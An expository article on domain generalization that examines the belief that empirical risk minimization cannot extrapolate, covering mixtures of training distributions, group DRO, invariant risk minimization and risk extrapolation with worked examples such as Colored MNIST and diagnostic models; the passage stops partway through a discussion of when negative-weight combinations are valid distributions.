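# Interpolation and extrapolation between training distributions, and the belief that empirical risk minimization cannot extrapolate

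## Training on several distributions and testing on another

Supervised machine learning fits a predictor to labelled examples and applies it to new ones. The standard theory assumes that both sets of examples come from the same probability distribution, but in practice they often do not. A hospital may use a diagnostic model trained on scans from other hospitals, or a biologist may run a species classifier on pictures from a valley not covered by the training data. Each distribution that data come from is called a *domain* (some authors write environment, group or sub-population). *Domain generalization* means training on several domains to do well on one that the learner has not seen. This is a stricter setting than domain adaptation, where the learner gets at least unlabelled data from the test domain.

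The simplest approach, *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), is to pool all the training data and choose the predictor with the lowest average loss. Many researchers believe that ERM works when the test domain lies between the training domains and fails when it lies beyond them. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) set out to test that belief mathematically in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*.

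### A cow on a beach

The standard example is a photograph of a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the tags a commercial service gave to three pictures of cows. For a cow on a pasture, the top tags were "cow" and "pasture", each with a confidence of 0.99. The other two pictures showed cows at the seaside. The top five tags for one included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal, and the tags for the other included "mammal" but not "cow".

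Three pictures are weak evidence. The paper's stronger evidence comes from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by motion or heat. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misidentified 19% of the animals in pictures taken at the same locations on other days, and 41% in pictures from nine new locations. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two sets of locations, so it probably does not explain the gap.

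*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned the cow example into a thought experiment. A network learns to tell cows from camels using pictures in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so it ends up sorting the pictures by the colour of the landscape. (*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) wrongly describes this as an experiment that Beery and colleagues ran.) Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cows are on pasture in one and 90% in the other. This difference suggests that the background is not a dependable sign of a cow. ERM does not use the difference, because pooling the pictures discards the record of which country each came from. Bottou described the problem as "Nature does not shuffle the data. We do!" in *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance*, a 2020 talk on the same work.

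In symbols, domain $e$ is a distribution $P_e$ over pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$. The *risk* of a predictor $f$ on that domain is its expected loss there:

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

With $n_e$ examples from domain $e$ and $n$ in all, ERM minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\ell\big(f(x_i^e),y_i^e\big),$$

an estimate of the average of the risks $R_e(f)$ with weights $n_e/n$. A domain counts for more if it supplied more data. Beyond that, domain membership plays no part.

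### What changes from one domain to the next

A distribution over inputs and labels factors as $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$, and either factor can change. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) uses the usual names, *covariate shift* for a change in the inputs, $P(x)$, and *concept shift* for a change in the relation of inputs to labels, $P(y\mid x)$.

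The cow on the beach looks like a change only in the inputs, since anyone who sees the whole picture, in any country, will call it a cow. ERM would get it right given a flexible enough model and enough pictures of cows on sand, but the training data contain hardly any. In the dialogue that closes their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues grant that when people produce the labels by looking at the inputs, $P(y\mid x)$ often stays the same across domains, and ERM then "has great chances of succeeding". ERM can still fail if there is too little data or model capacity, or if test inputs fall in a region that no training domain covers.

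A change in the relation between inputs and labels is harder to handle. Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, a dataset with such a change, from pictures of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, except that a random quarter of the labels are flipped. Each picture then gets a colour, with red standing for label 1 and green for label 0. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. The probability that a red 3 has label 1 is therefore 57% in the first training domain, 75% in the second and under 4% in the test domain. The most likely label for the same picture changes in the test domain, and no amount of extra data from the two training domains would reveal this. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain, where random guessing would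 get 50%.

How often the mapping from inputs to labels changes between domains matters a good deal for the belief that ERM cannot extrapolate. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz assembled seven image datasets for comparing methods. They judged that in all but Colored MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably not how images map to labels. In *OoD Bench* (2022), Ye and colleagues make a similar distinction between "diversity shift" and "correlation shift", and note that research had long concentrated on datasets with diversity shift.

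### Average case and worst case

What counts as doing well on an unseen domain also needs settling. The worst-case aim is to solve

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{test}}} R_e(f),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{test}}$ is the set of domains that might turn up. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) poses domain generalization in this form, with the maximum running over all domains, seen and unseen. The average-case aim treats domains as random draws from some wider population and asks for a low expected risk over the draw. One of the procedures that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use for tuning methods rests on this assumption: it holds out each training domain in turn and averages the results.

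Minimizing average error and minimizing worst-case error can favour different predictors. In Colored MNIST, a rule based on colour is wrong 20% and 10% of the time in the two training domains and 90% of the time in the test domain, while the best possible rule based on shape is wrong 25% of the time in every domain. Suppose that nine out of ten future domains are like the training domains and the tenth reverses the colours. The colour rule then has the lower average error, at 22.5%, although its worst-case error is 90%.

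Rosenfeld and colleagues accept the worst-case aim for safety-critical uses but find it too conservative elsewhere, because nobody chooses the next hospital or valley to make the predictor fail. They instead analyze a learner that faces many test domains in sequence, and compare its total loss with that of the best single predictor in hindsight.

### Four claims in one

The belief about ERM bundles together four claims:

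- ERM does well on test domains that lie between the training domains.
- ERM does badly on test domains that lie beyond them.
- Some other method does better there.
- Extrapolation is harder than interpolation for every learner.

ERM may do badly beyond the training domains because extrapolation is too hard for every method, or because ERM is worse at it than some other method. Only the second would be a reason to replace ERM, so anyone who cites the belief that ERM cannot extrapolate to motivate a new algorithm also needs to show that another method does better. Calling extrapolation "harder" is also ambiguous, since it may require more data, more computation, or both.

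The belief that ERM cannot extrapolate appears early, in papers that proposed alternatives to ERM. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which looks for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. They contrast IRM with robust learning, which minimizes the worst risk over the training domains. They write that robust learning generalizes across interpolations of the training domains, while IRM "buys extrapolation powers". They treat ERM as a special case of robust learning, with equal weights on the domains, so the contrast applies to ERM too.

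Arjovsky and colleagues use a small regression problem as an example. A cause $x_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The outcome $y$ equals $x_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and an effect $x_2$ equals $y$ plus noise of variance 1. The training domains have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. Because $x_2$ tracks $y$ closely, ERM on equal amounts of data from each domain puts a weight of 15/16 on $x_2$ and 1/16 on $x_1$. The invariant rule predicts $y$ from $x_1$ alone. According to the paper, robust learning gives predictors that work well for $\sigma$ between 10 and 20 (here they give the range in terms of $\sigma$, not $\sigma^2$), and IRM gives predictors that work well for all $\sigma$.

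Even in the example that introduced the contrast with IRM, ERM extrapolates well in one direction and very badly in others. The expected squared error of the ERM rule is $(\sigma^2+225)/256$, and that of the invariant rule is $\sigma^2$. At $\sigma^2=100$, far beyond the training domains, ERM's error is about 1.3 and the invariant rule's is 100. ERM has the larger error when $\sigma^2$ is below about 0.9, and its error can grow without limit when an intervention changes $x_2$ directly, as in one of the paper's test domains, which sets $x_2$ to a million.

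Bottou's talk makes the same case with search queries in a part called "From interpolation to extrapolation". Over four days, some queries become rarer, such as "back to school", and others become more common, so tomorrow's mix may not be any blend of the past four days. The robust approach guarantees a maximal error only for such blends, and Bottou concludes, "Interpolating is not enough." The guarantee is indeed limited, but that doesn't mean the approach fails outside those blends. Krueger and colleagues likewise assume that test domains differ from one another in the same ways as training domains, but to a greater degree, and they offer a method for these larger shifts.

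*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that IRM in its practical, linear form can generalize worse than ERM, even on very simple problems close to the ones that motivated IRM. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), on text classification, still presents IRM as the remedy for ERM's failure to generalize, provided that the misleading correlations vary across the training domains while the useful ones stay fixed.

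### Why the belief lacked support

Rosenfeld and colleagues call it "folklore" that extrapolation is harder than interpolation, and say that people understood such claims intuitively rather than mathematically. One obstacle to a mathematical treatment was that "interpolation" and "extrapolation" had no agreed meaning. Rosenfeld and colleagues count any mixture of the training distributions as interpolation, and define extrapolation by allowing some of the mixture weights to be slightly negative, a definition they take from Krueger and colleagues. Arjovsky and colleagues treat mixtures of domains and values of $\sigma$ as interchangeable, but mixing data with $\sigma^2=10$ and data with $\sigma^2=20$ does not produce data with $\sigma^2=15$. This does not affect their example, because the expected squared error of a linear rule there is a straight-line function of $\sigma^2$. More recently,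 *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) uses "extrapolate" to mean generalizing from an observed region of inputs to all other inputs. It proves that some division of the inputs into training and test regions makes generalization fail for some target, however small the class of candidate rules and however large the training set.

The words have two other uses that have little to do with the belief. In one, a test input counts as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs, meaning it is a weighted average of them. Krueger and colleagues adopt this definition in an appendix and point out that generalization in high dimensions then requires extrapolation, even when training and test data come from the same distribution. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that the dataset would have to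 grow exponentially with the dimension to keep new samples inside the hull. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, finds that test images fall outside the hull both as raw pixels and in a 64-dimensional space of learned features. By this definition, an image classifier trained with ERM extrapolates successfully whenever it does well on an ordinary test set. In the other use, "interpolation" means fitting the training data with zero error. Rosenfeld and colleagues use the word this way once, when they mention neural networks "in the interpolation regime".

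There were also few theorems. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that in a linear setting, with enough sufficiently varied training domains, a rule that is invariant across the training domains is invariant across all domains. Krueger and colleagues prove that their principle recovers the causal rule under certain assumptions. Neither result compares the difficulty of interpolation and extrapolation. Rosenfeld and colleagues also cite an earlier upper bound on the error outside the mixtures of training domains, which grows with the test domain's distance from those mixtures. But an upper bound only limits how large the error can be, so it cannot show that extrapolation is harder.

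Rosenfeld and colleagues complain that papers in this field tend to train on one set of domains and test on a single other one, chosen to be hard for the predictor. Colored MNIST, for example, has one test domain, in which its makers reversed the relation between colour and label so that any method relying on colour would fail. This shows that ERM can fail, but not how often it does. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out every domain of each dataset in turn and averaged the results, no method beat ERM by more than about one percentage point. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) states that most alternatives outperform ERM on toy problems such as Colored MNIST, but none does so significantly on realistic ones.

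## Interpolation as a mixture of the training distributions

Rosenfeld and colleagues define interpolation as mixing the training domains in any proportions. Write $p^e(x,y)$ for the probability (or density) that domain $e$ gives to an input $x$ with label $y$. An interpolation of the domains $1,\dots,E$ is then any distribution

$$p^{\lambda}=\sum_{e=1}^{E}\lambda_e\,p^e,\qquad \lambda_e\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{e=1}^{E}\lambda_e=1.$$

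Sampling from $p^\lambda$ means choosing a domain $e$ with probability $\lambda_e$ and then drawing an example from that domain. Every example in a mixture could therefore have come from some training domain, and only the proportions are new. The pooled data that ERM trains on come from one such mixture, with weights $n_e/n$.

The set of mixtures is a line segment for two domains, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. In the triangle, each corner is a training domain, points on an edge mix two domains, and points inside mix all three. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues treat a distribution as a point with one coordinate for every possible pair of input and label. If the input has three possible values and the label has two, the triangle lies in six-dimensional space. Images have far more possible values, but the triangle is still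 two-dimensional, so a test distribution that mixes three domains can vary in only two independent directions.

In Colored MNIST's two training domains, the colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time, so in an equal mixture of the two it agrees 85% of the time. The domains differ only in this rate, which makes the mixture exactly the domain that Arjovsky and colleagues would have made by setting the rate to 85%. Their test domain has a rate of 10%, which is outside the 80% to 90% range that mixtures of the training domains can reach.

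### Risk is linear in the weights

The definition is convenient because the risk of a fixed predictor on a mixture is the weighted average of its risks on the training domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this as a lemma. Writing the expectation as an integral and exchanging it with the finite sum gives

$$R_\lambda(f)=\int \Big[\sum_e \lambda_e\,p^e(x,y)\Big]\ell(f(x),y)\,d(x,y)=\sum_e\lambda_e\int p^e(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y)\,d(x,y)=\sum_e \lambda_e R_e(f).$$

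The only requirement is that the risks are finite. The predictor can be a neural network and the loss can have any shape.

For example, the colour rule in Colored MNIST has error rates of 20% and 10% in the two training domains. A batch of 1,000 pictures with 300 from the first domain and 700 from the second should contain 60 + 70 = 130 errors. The error rate is 13%, which equals 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10%.

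*Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching* (Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of mixtures of the training domains their convex hull. Assuming that all domains share one labelling rule, the paper bounds the risk on a test domain inside the hull by the weighted average of the training risks plus a term that measures how much the training domains differ from one another. Under that assumption, the risk equals the weighted average, so the extra term is unnecessary.

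### The worst mixture is one of the training domains

Suppose a learner wants a predictor that does well on every mixture, including the least favourable one. There are infinitely many mixtures, so this looks like a much stronger demand than doing well on the $E$ training domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that the two demands are the same:

$$\min_f\ \max_{\lambda}\ R_\lambda(f)\;=\;\min_f\ \max_{e}\ R_e(f).$$

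The proof takes two steps. Fix a predictor and let domain 1 be the one on which its risk is highest. Every other risk can then be written as $R_e = R_1 - d_e$ with $d_e\ge 0$, and by linearity

$$R_\lambda = R_1-\sum_e \lambda_e d_e\ \le\ R_1.$$

No mixture has a higher risk than domain 1, and domain 1 is itself a mixture, with all the weight on one domain. For each predictor, the maximum risk over the mixtures therefore equals the maximum over the training domains, and the predictor that minimizes one maximum also minimizes the other.

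The right-hand side is the objective of *group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define the possible test distributions as all mixtures of known groups, and then reduce the problem to the worst group in the same way. In practice they replace each risk with the average loss on that group's training examples:

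$$\min_f\ \max_{e}\ \frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\ell\big(f(x_i^e),y_i^e\big).$$

The learner needs to know which group each training example belongs to, but it doesn't need this at test time.

By Proposition 1, any predictor whose risk is at most $r$ on every training domain also has risk at most $r$ on every mixture of those domains, however it was trained. This includes predictors trained by ERM, although Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, construct a case in which ERM's worst risk stays above the lowest achievable worst risk even with unlimited data.

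The guarantee can also be of little use. In Colored MNIST, group DRO selects the colour rule over the best shape rule because its worst training error is 20%, compared with 25% for the shape rule. The colour rule's error stays within 20% on every mixture of the training distributions, but this limit does not hold in the test domain, where the colours are reversed.

Proposition 1 also means that a single domain can dominate training. If one domain has much noisier labels than the others, its risk may be the highest for every reasonable predictor, and group DRO then minimizes that domain's risk alone. This becomes more likely with many domains. Mohri and colleagues, whose domains can be individual phones, advise clustering the domains when there are very many.

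### Earlier uses of mixtures

The mixture definition is older than the argument about whether ERM can extrapolate. It suits problems in which the learner knows the groups behind the data but not each group's share at test time. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, credit Mansour and colleagues with the first formal treatment, in 2008 and 2009. One of their examples is speech recognition, where different groups of speakers yield different acoustic models and the target population is a mixture of those groups. Privacy or storage limits may prevent pooling the recordings, so the task is to combine the existing models into one that works for any mixture.

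Hoffman and colleagues show that using fixed weights to average the outputs of models trained on different source domains can fail on mixtures of those domains, even in very simple cases. Their rule gives each model more weight on inputs that its own domain is likely to produce. They adjust the rule until the combined model has nearly the same risk on every source domain. Because risk is linear in the mixture weights, the combined model also has nearly the same risk on every mixture. If all the domains label inputs in the same way and each original model has a loss of at most $\epsilon$ on its own domain, some such combination has a loss barely above $\epsilon$ on any mixture.

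Mohri and colleagues use mixtures for federated learning, in which many devices (clients) train a shared model without handing over their data. Whether a phone takes part may depend on whether it is charging or connected to the internet, so the mixture weights in training may differ from those in use. In their example, most of the training data come from expensive phones. Software engineers and other technical people make up 70% of the users of these phones, but 5% of the users of most other phones. A second motive is fairness, since a low worst-case risk means that the risk is low for every group. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) also assumes that the target is a mixture of the clients' distributions with unknown weights.

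Another reason to work with mixtures is that robust training can be pointless when the weights on the training data are allowed to vary more freely. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) studied a method that guards against reweighting of individual examples, up to a limit on the total change. They proved that, when the loss is the error rate, classifiers rank in the same order by worst-case risk as by ordinary error rate, as long as the worst case is below 100%. The worst reweighting moves weight onto whatever the classifier gets wrong, so a classifier with fewer errors is also better in the worst case. They therefore required all examples in a group to share one weight, an assumption they trace to *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift* (Sugiyama and Storkey, 2006). The user chooses the groups, which might be sub-types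 of a disease, such as influenza A, B and C, or the times and places of data collection, because data collected in the same situation are likely to "share the same destiny".

Unlike Rosenfeld and colleagues, Hu and colleagues keep a limit $\delta$ on how far the group shares may move from their training values, so the worst case need not be a corner. For one common measure of the change, and a small enough limit, the worst-case risk is

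$$\text{average risk}+\sqrt{\delta}\times\text{standard deviation of the risk across groups}.$$

If two groups of equal size have error rates of 10% and 20%, the average is 15% and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points. At $\delta=0.25$ the worst-case error is 17.5%, from a mixture with three quarters of its weight on the harder group. At $\delta=1$ it is 20%, with all the weight on that group, as in Proposition 1.

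Sagawa and colleagues use groups to deal with misleading correlations. They built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water and land, usually matching the bird to the background, and divided it into four groups, one for each combination. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. A test set full of waterbirds on land is still a mixture of the four groups, so group DRO guards against it.

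Rosenfeld and colleagues also cite *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) as an earlier use of reweighting, but that paper considers a different set of test distributions. It treats the training data as a mixture and the test distribution as one of the mixture's unknown components. The method is meant for cases where nobody has recorded the groups, such as when US law stops lenders from asking applicants about race. It guards against a shift to any sub-population that makes up at least some minimum share of the training inputs. With a minimum of 10%, these sub-populations are all the input distributions that give no input more than ten times its training probability. They need not be mixtures of domains the learner knows.

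### New blends of patients, and images at a new angle

A hospital whose patients are a new mix of known groups is an example of interpolation. Suppose a diagnostic model has error rates of 4%, 6% and 12% on young, middle-aged and old patients, and a new hospital's patients are 20% young, 30% middle-aged and 50% old. The error rate there will be 0.8% + 1.8% + 6% = 8.6%, and no mix of the three groups can push it above 12%. This assumes that, within each age group, the scans and their relation to the diagnosis are alike across hospitals. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* recommends good performance on every sub-population to protect against changes in demographics. The mix matters most when error rates differ widely between groups. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, warn that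 clinical models with good average accuracy may do drastically worse for some groups of patients.

Whether the new hospital counts as interpolation depends on how the training data are divided. Two training hospitals might differ only in their share of old patients, 20% in one and 40% in the other, while the new hospital has 60%. The new hospital lies outside the set of mixtures if the domains are hospitals but inside it if the domains are age groups, even though the training data are the same. Similarly, the test domain of Colored MNIST lies outside the segment between the two training domains, but it is a mixture of the four groups formed by colour and label. Anyone who knows in advance that colour is the problem can turn this extrapolation into interpolation by regrouping the pictures. Albuquerque and colleagues add that collecting data from more diverse training domains makes a new domain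 more likely to fall among their mixtures.

No regrouping helps if the new hospital's images look different from all the earlier ones. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) notes that work on several training domains often assumes mixtures, but it uses another model for a dataset of cell images whose colours and stain patterns vary between hospitals. In this model, each hospital applies its own transformation to an underlying image. If a new hospital's stain is halfway in colour between two familiar ones, mixing images from the familiar hospitals doesn't produce any image with the new stain.

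Suppose one training domain consists of upright images and the other of the same images rotated by 30 degrees. Ignoring the occasional picture that was tilted to begin with, both domains give an image rotated by 15 degrees a probability of zero, so every mixture of them does too. A domain of images rotated by 15 degrees is therefore outside the set of mixtures, although most people would say it lies between the two training domains.

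Proposition 1 therefore guarantees nothing for images rotated by 15 degrees. A classifier could be right on every upright image and every image rotated by 30 degrees, and so have zero risk on all mixtures, yet be wrong on every image rotated by 15 degrees. A real neural network would probably do much better, but only because it tends to treat similar images similarly. A mixture is defined only by how often each exact pair of input and label occurs, so the similarity between images doesn't affect it.

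The halfway point in Colored MNIST was a mixture because the probability of each coloured picture is linear in the rate at which colour and label agree. The probability of a given rotated image is not linear in the angle of rotation. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that reweighting may suit sub-populations but may not suit extrapolation to new domains, and the rotated images show that it can be a poor model even of interpolation. In a footnote, they say that with a model of how the data arise, it would be natural to interpolate its parameters instead. For the rotated images the parameter is the angle, so the halfway point between 0 and 30 degrees is 15 degrees.

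## Extrapolation as reweighting with negative weights

Mixtures of the training domains cannot reach beyond them, so a definition of extrapolation has to allow something more. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues let some of the weights fall below zero. The weights on the $E$ training domains must satisfy

$$\sum_{e=1}^{E}\lambda_e=1,\qquad \lambda_e\ge-\alpha,$$

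where the user chooses $\alpha$. Rosenfeld and colleagues call the results "bounded affine" combinations, but *negative-weight combinations* is a plainer name. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives back the mixtures.

Take the two training hospitals that differ only in their share of old patients, 20% in one and 40% in the other. Weights of −1 and 2 give a share of 2 × 40% − 20% = 60%, which is the share at the new hospital that no mixture could reach. The combination takes the difference between the training hospitals and carries it further in the same direction. (The test domain of Colored MNIST is also such a combination, with weights of 8 and −7.)

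Negative weights lengthen the line segment of mixtures at both ends when there are two domains, and enlarge the triangle when there are three. With $E$ domains, each new corner has a weight of $1+(E-1)\alpha$ on one domain and $-\alpha$ on all the others, and the shape grows by a factor of $1+E\alpha$ around the equal mixture. For the same $\alpha$, this factor is larger when there are more domains. At $\alpha=0.5$, it is 2 for two domains and 3 for four.

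### The worst combination

Suppose an adversary sees the predictor and then picks the combination with the highest weighted risk. As in the proof for mixtures, let domain 1 have the highest risk and write $R_e=R_1-d_e$, so that the weighted risk is

$$\sum_e\lambda_eR_e=R_1-\sum_e\lambda_ed_e.$$

The adversary now does best by giving each easier domain a weight of $-\alpha$, which leaves $1+(E-1)\alpha$ for domain 1. The worst case is

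$$R_1+\alpha\sum_e(R_1-R_e)=(1+E\alpha)\max_eR_e-\alpha\sum_eR_e.$$

Krueger and colleagues call the method of minimizing this quantity *minimax risk extrapolation*, or MM-REx. Writing $\bar R$ for the average of the training risks, the same quantity equals

$$\bar R+(1+E\alpha)\big(\max_eR_e-\bar R\big).$$

So the learner minimizes the average risk plus a penalty on the gap between the highest risk and the average. The penalty is zero when all the risks are equal.

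The penalty can make MM-REx select a model that is worse on every training group. The diagnostic model described earlier has error rates of 4%, 6% and 12% on young, middle-aged and old patients, so its worst case is 12% at $\alpha=0$ and 13.4% at $\alpha=0.1$. A second model with an error rate of 13% on every group has a worst case of 13% for any $\alpha$, so MM-REx selects it at $\alpha=0.1$, even though it does worse on every mixture of the three groups. This choice makes sense only if future patients could come from a distribution that is outside those mixtures and on which the first model would do worse than the second.

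The argument for equal risks is that a predictor with risk $r$ on every training domain has weighted risk $r\sum_e\lambda_e=r$ for every combination, however large $\alpha$ is. If the risks differ, the trend that makes one domain harder than another may continue past the harder domain, and the risk would then keep rising.

### From ERM to equal risks

ERM, group DRO and MM-REx minimize the same objective with different values of $\alpha$. At $\alpha=-1/E$, every weight must be at least $1/E$, so all the weights equal $1/E$ and the objective is the average risk, as in ERM with equal amounts of data from each domain. At $\alpha=0$, the objective is the highest training risk, as in group DRO. As $\alpha$ grows, the objective grows without limit unless all the risks are equal, because it is at least $\max_eR_e$ plus $\alpha$ times the largest difference between any two risks. In the limit, MM-REx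 selects the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risks are equal across domains, if there are any.

For example, suppose that 60% of examples with a certain input have label 1 in one domain, and 80% do in the other. The model must predict the probability of label 1 and is scored by logarithmic loss. ERM on equal amounts of data from each domain predicts 70%. Group DRO predicts 60%, which is the best prediction for the harder domain. MM-REx predicts 55% at $\alpha=0.25$, and 50% once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5. A prediction of 50% has the same loss for either label, so changing the label frequencies can't raise the loss. Krueger and colleagues use a similar example with three possible inputs, and describe the effect as telling the model not to bother predicting the label where its frequency varies.

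Equal risks are a sensible aim only if the domains are equally hard to begin with. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their approach fails when the labels are noisier in some domains than in others, because even the right rule then has unequal risks. In the regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the noise in $y$ differs between the training domains, so the invariant rule has unequal risks. The only linear rule with equal risks predicts that $y$ equals its effect $x_2$. Its expected squared error is 1 for every value of $\sigma^2$, but this doesn't guarantee anything about its error under an intervention on $x_2$. Krueger and colleagues tried correcting each risk for the variance of $y$ in that domain, but this didn't solve the problem.

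### The variance penalty used in practice

MM-REx is awkward to train. Its gradient jumps whenever a different domain becomes the hardest, and Krueger and colleagues found that once the risks were close together, the hardest domain changed rapidly from one step to the next. For most of their experiments they therefore used *variance risk extrapolation*, or V-REx, which minimizes

$$\sum_eR_e+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_E).$$

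Setting $\beta=0$ gives ERM with equal weights, and a very large $\beta$ forces the risks to be equal.

V-REx also gives some domains negative weight, though less visibly. Differentiating the objective with respect to $R_e$ gives domain $e$ a weight of $1+\tfrac{2\beta}{E}(R_e-\bar R)$. The weight is negative when the domain's risk is more than $E/(2\beta)$ below the average, and training then pushes that risk up. In an experiment on company finances with three training domains, Krueger and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10,000, so a domain's weight became negative once its risk was more than 0.00015 below the average.

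The timing of the penalty also matters. In their experiments, a strong penalty early in training pushed the network towards a constant prediction before it had learned anything useful. A penalty that came too late had little effect, because a large network can memorize its training data, which makes all the training losses close to zero and therefore nearly equal. The penalty acts on the measured losses, which may be poor estimates of the true risks.

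Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) object in *Risk Variance Penalization* that the name V-REx is misleading because the method was never derived from risk extrapolation. They replace the variance with the standard deviation and minimize $\bar R+\lambda\,\mathrm{sd}(R_1,\dots,R_E)$. For two domains this is exactly MM-REx, with $\lambda=1+2\alpha$. They call the two methods equivalent in general, but for three or more domains the matching $\lambda$ depends on the predictor. For example, risks of 10%, 10% and 20% have the same standard deviation as risks of 10%, 20% and 20%, about 4.7 percentage points. But the highest risk exceeds the average by 6.7 points in the first case and 3.3 in the second, so the MM-REx penalty is twice as large in the first.

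In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) apply negative weights to the penalty in the practical version of IRM instead of to the risks. That penalty is the square of an average gradient, which is not linear in the distribution, so the algebra above doesn't apply. They replace it with the average of the squared gradients, which is linear in the distribution and never smaller than the original penalty. They then use both the closed form of MM-REx and the variance version, and report better results than earlier variants of IRM.

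### The adversary still has only *E* choices

Extrapolation sounds harder than interpolation, and one might hope to see the difference in the worst-case objective. Rosenfeld and colleagues show in their Proposition 2 that the two problems have the same form. Writing $\mathrm{Extr}_\alpha$ for the set of negative-weight combinations,

$$\min_f\max_{\lambda\in\mathrm{Extr}_\alpha}\sum_e\lambda_eR_e(f)=\min_f\max_{e}\Big[(1+E\alpha)R_e(f)-\alpha\sum_{e'}R_{e'}(f)\Big].$$

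The sum on the right is the same whichever domain $e$ the adversary picks, so the adversary picks the domain with the highest risk, as it did for mixtures. We therefore need to consider only the $E$ corners.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that a single round of this game does not capture the intuition that extrapolation is fundamentally harder. I think they read the proposition correctly, but their conclusion is narrower than it may sound.

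The number of corners does not indicate how hard it is to find the best predictor for them. When some risks have negative weights, the objective may not be convex even if every risk is. The best worst-case guarantee cannot improve as $\alpha$ grows, because the adversary keeps its old options and gains new ones, but the same is true of any enlargement of the set of test distributions.

### When a combination is a real distribution

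A mixture of distributions is always a distribution. A negative-weight combination may not be one. For two domains, consider

$$q=(1+\alpha)\,p_2-\alpha\,p_1.$$

The values of $q$ always add up to one, but some of them may be negative. For $q$ to be a distribution, every example that domain 1 can produce must satisfy

$$\frac{p_1(x,y)}{p_2(x,y)}\le\frac{1+\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

Rearranging the definition of $q$ shows what this condition means:

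$$p_2=\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,p_1+\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,q.$$

If $q$ is a real distribution, domain 2 is a mixture that contains domain 1, and $q$ is what remains after removing domain 1's share. In statistics, estimating the largest possible share is called *mixture proportion estimation*. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) restates a 2010 result by Blanchard and colleagues that the largest share $\kappa$ of $p_1$ in $p_2$ is the lowest value of the ratio $p_2/p_1$, leaving aside sets of probability zero. The largest valid $\alpha$ is then $\kappa/(1-\kappa)$.

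*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) notes that $1-\kappa$ is the separation distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. So the further apart the training domains are by this measure, the less far we can extrapolate from them.

Three cases follow directly from the definition.

A coin lands heads with probability 0.4 in domain 1 and 0.6 in domain 2. The ratio $p_1/p_2$ is highest for tails, at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so $\alpha$ can be as large as 2. At that limit the probability of heads is 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 1, and a larger $\alpha$ would push it above 1. Swapping the domains gives a coin that always lands tails, so allowing negative weights makes every possible coin reachable.

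**Domains with no examples in common.** If domain 1 produces examples that domain 2 never does, then $q$ is negative on those examples for any $\alpha$ above zero. Upright images and images rotated by 30 degrees effectively have no examples in common. Neither do the three age groups, if the patient's age is an input. No real distribution of patients then justifies choosing the model that is worse for every group. At $\alpha=7$ the other model's worst-case "error rate" is 110%, which no distribution could produce.

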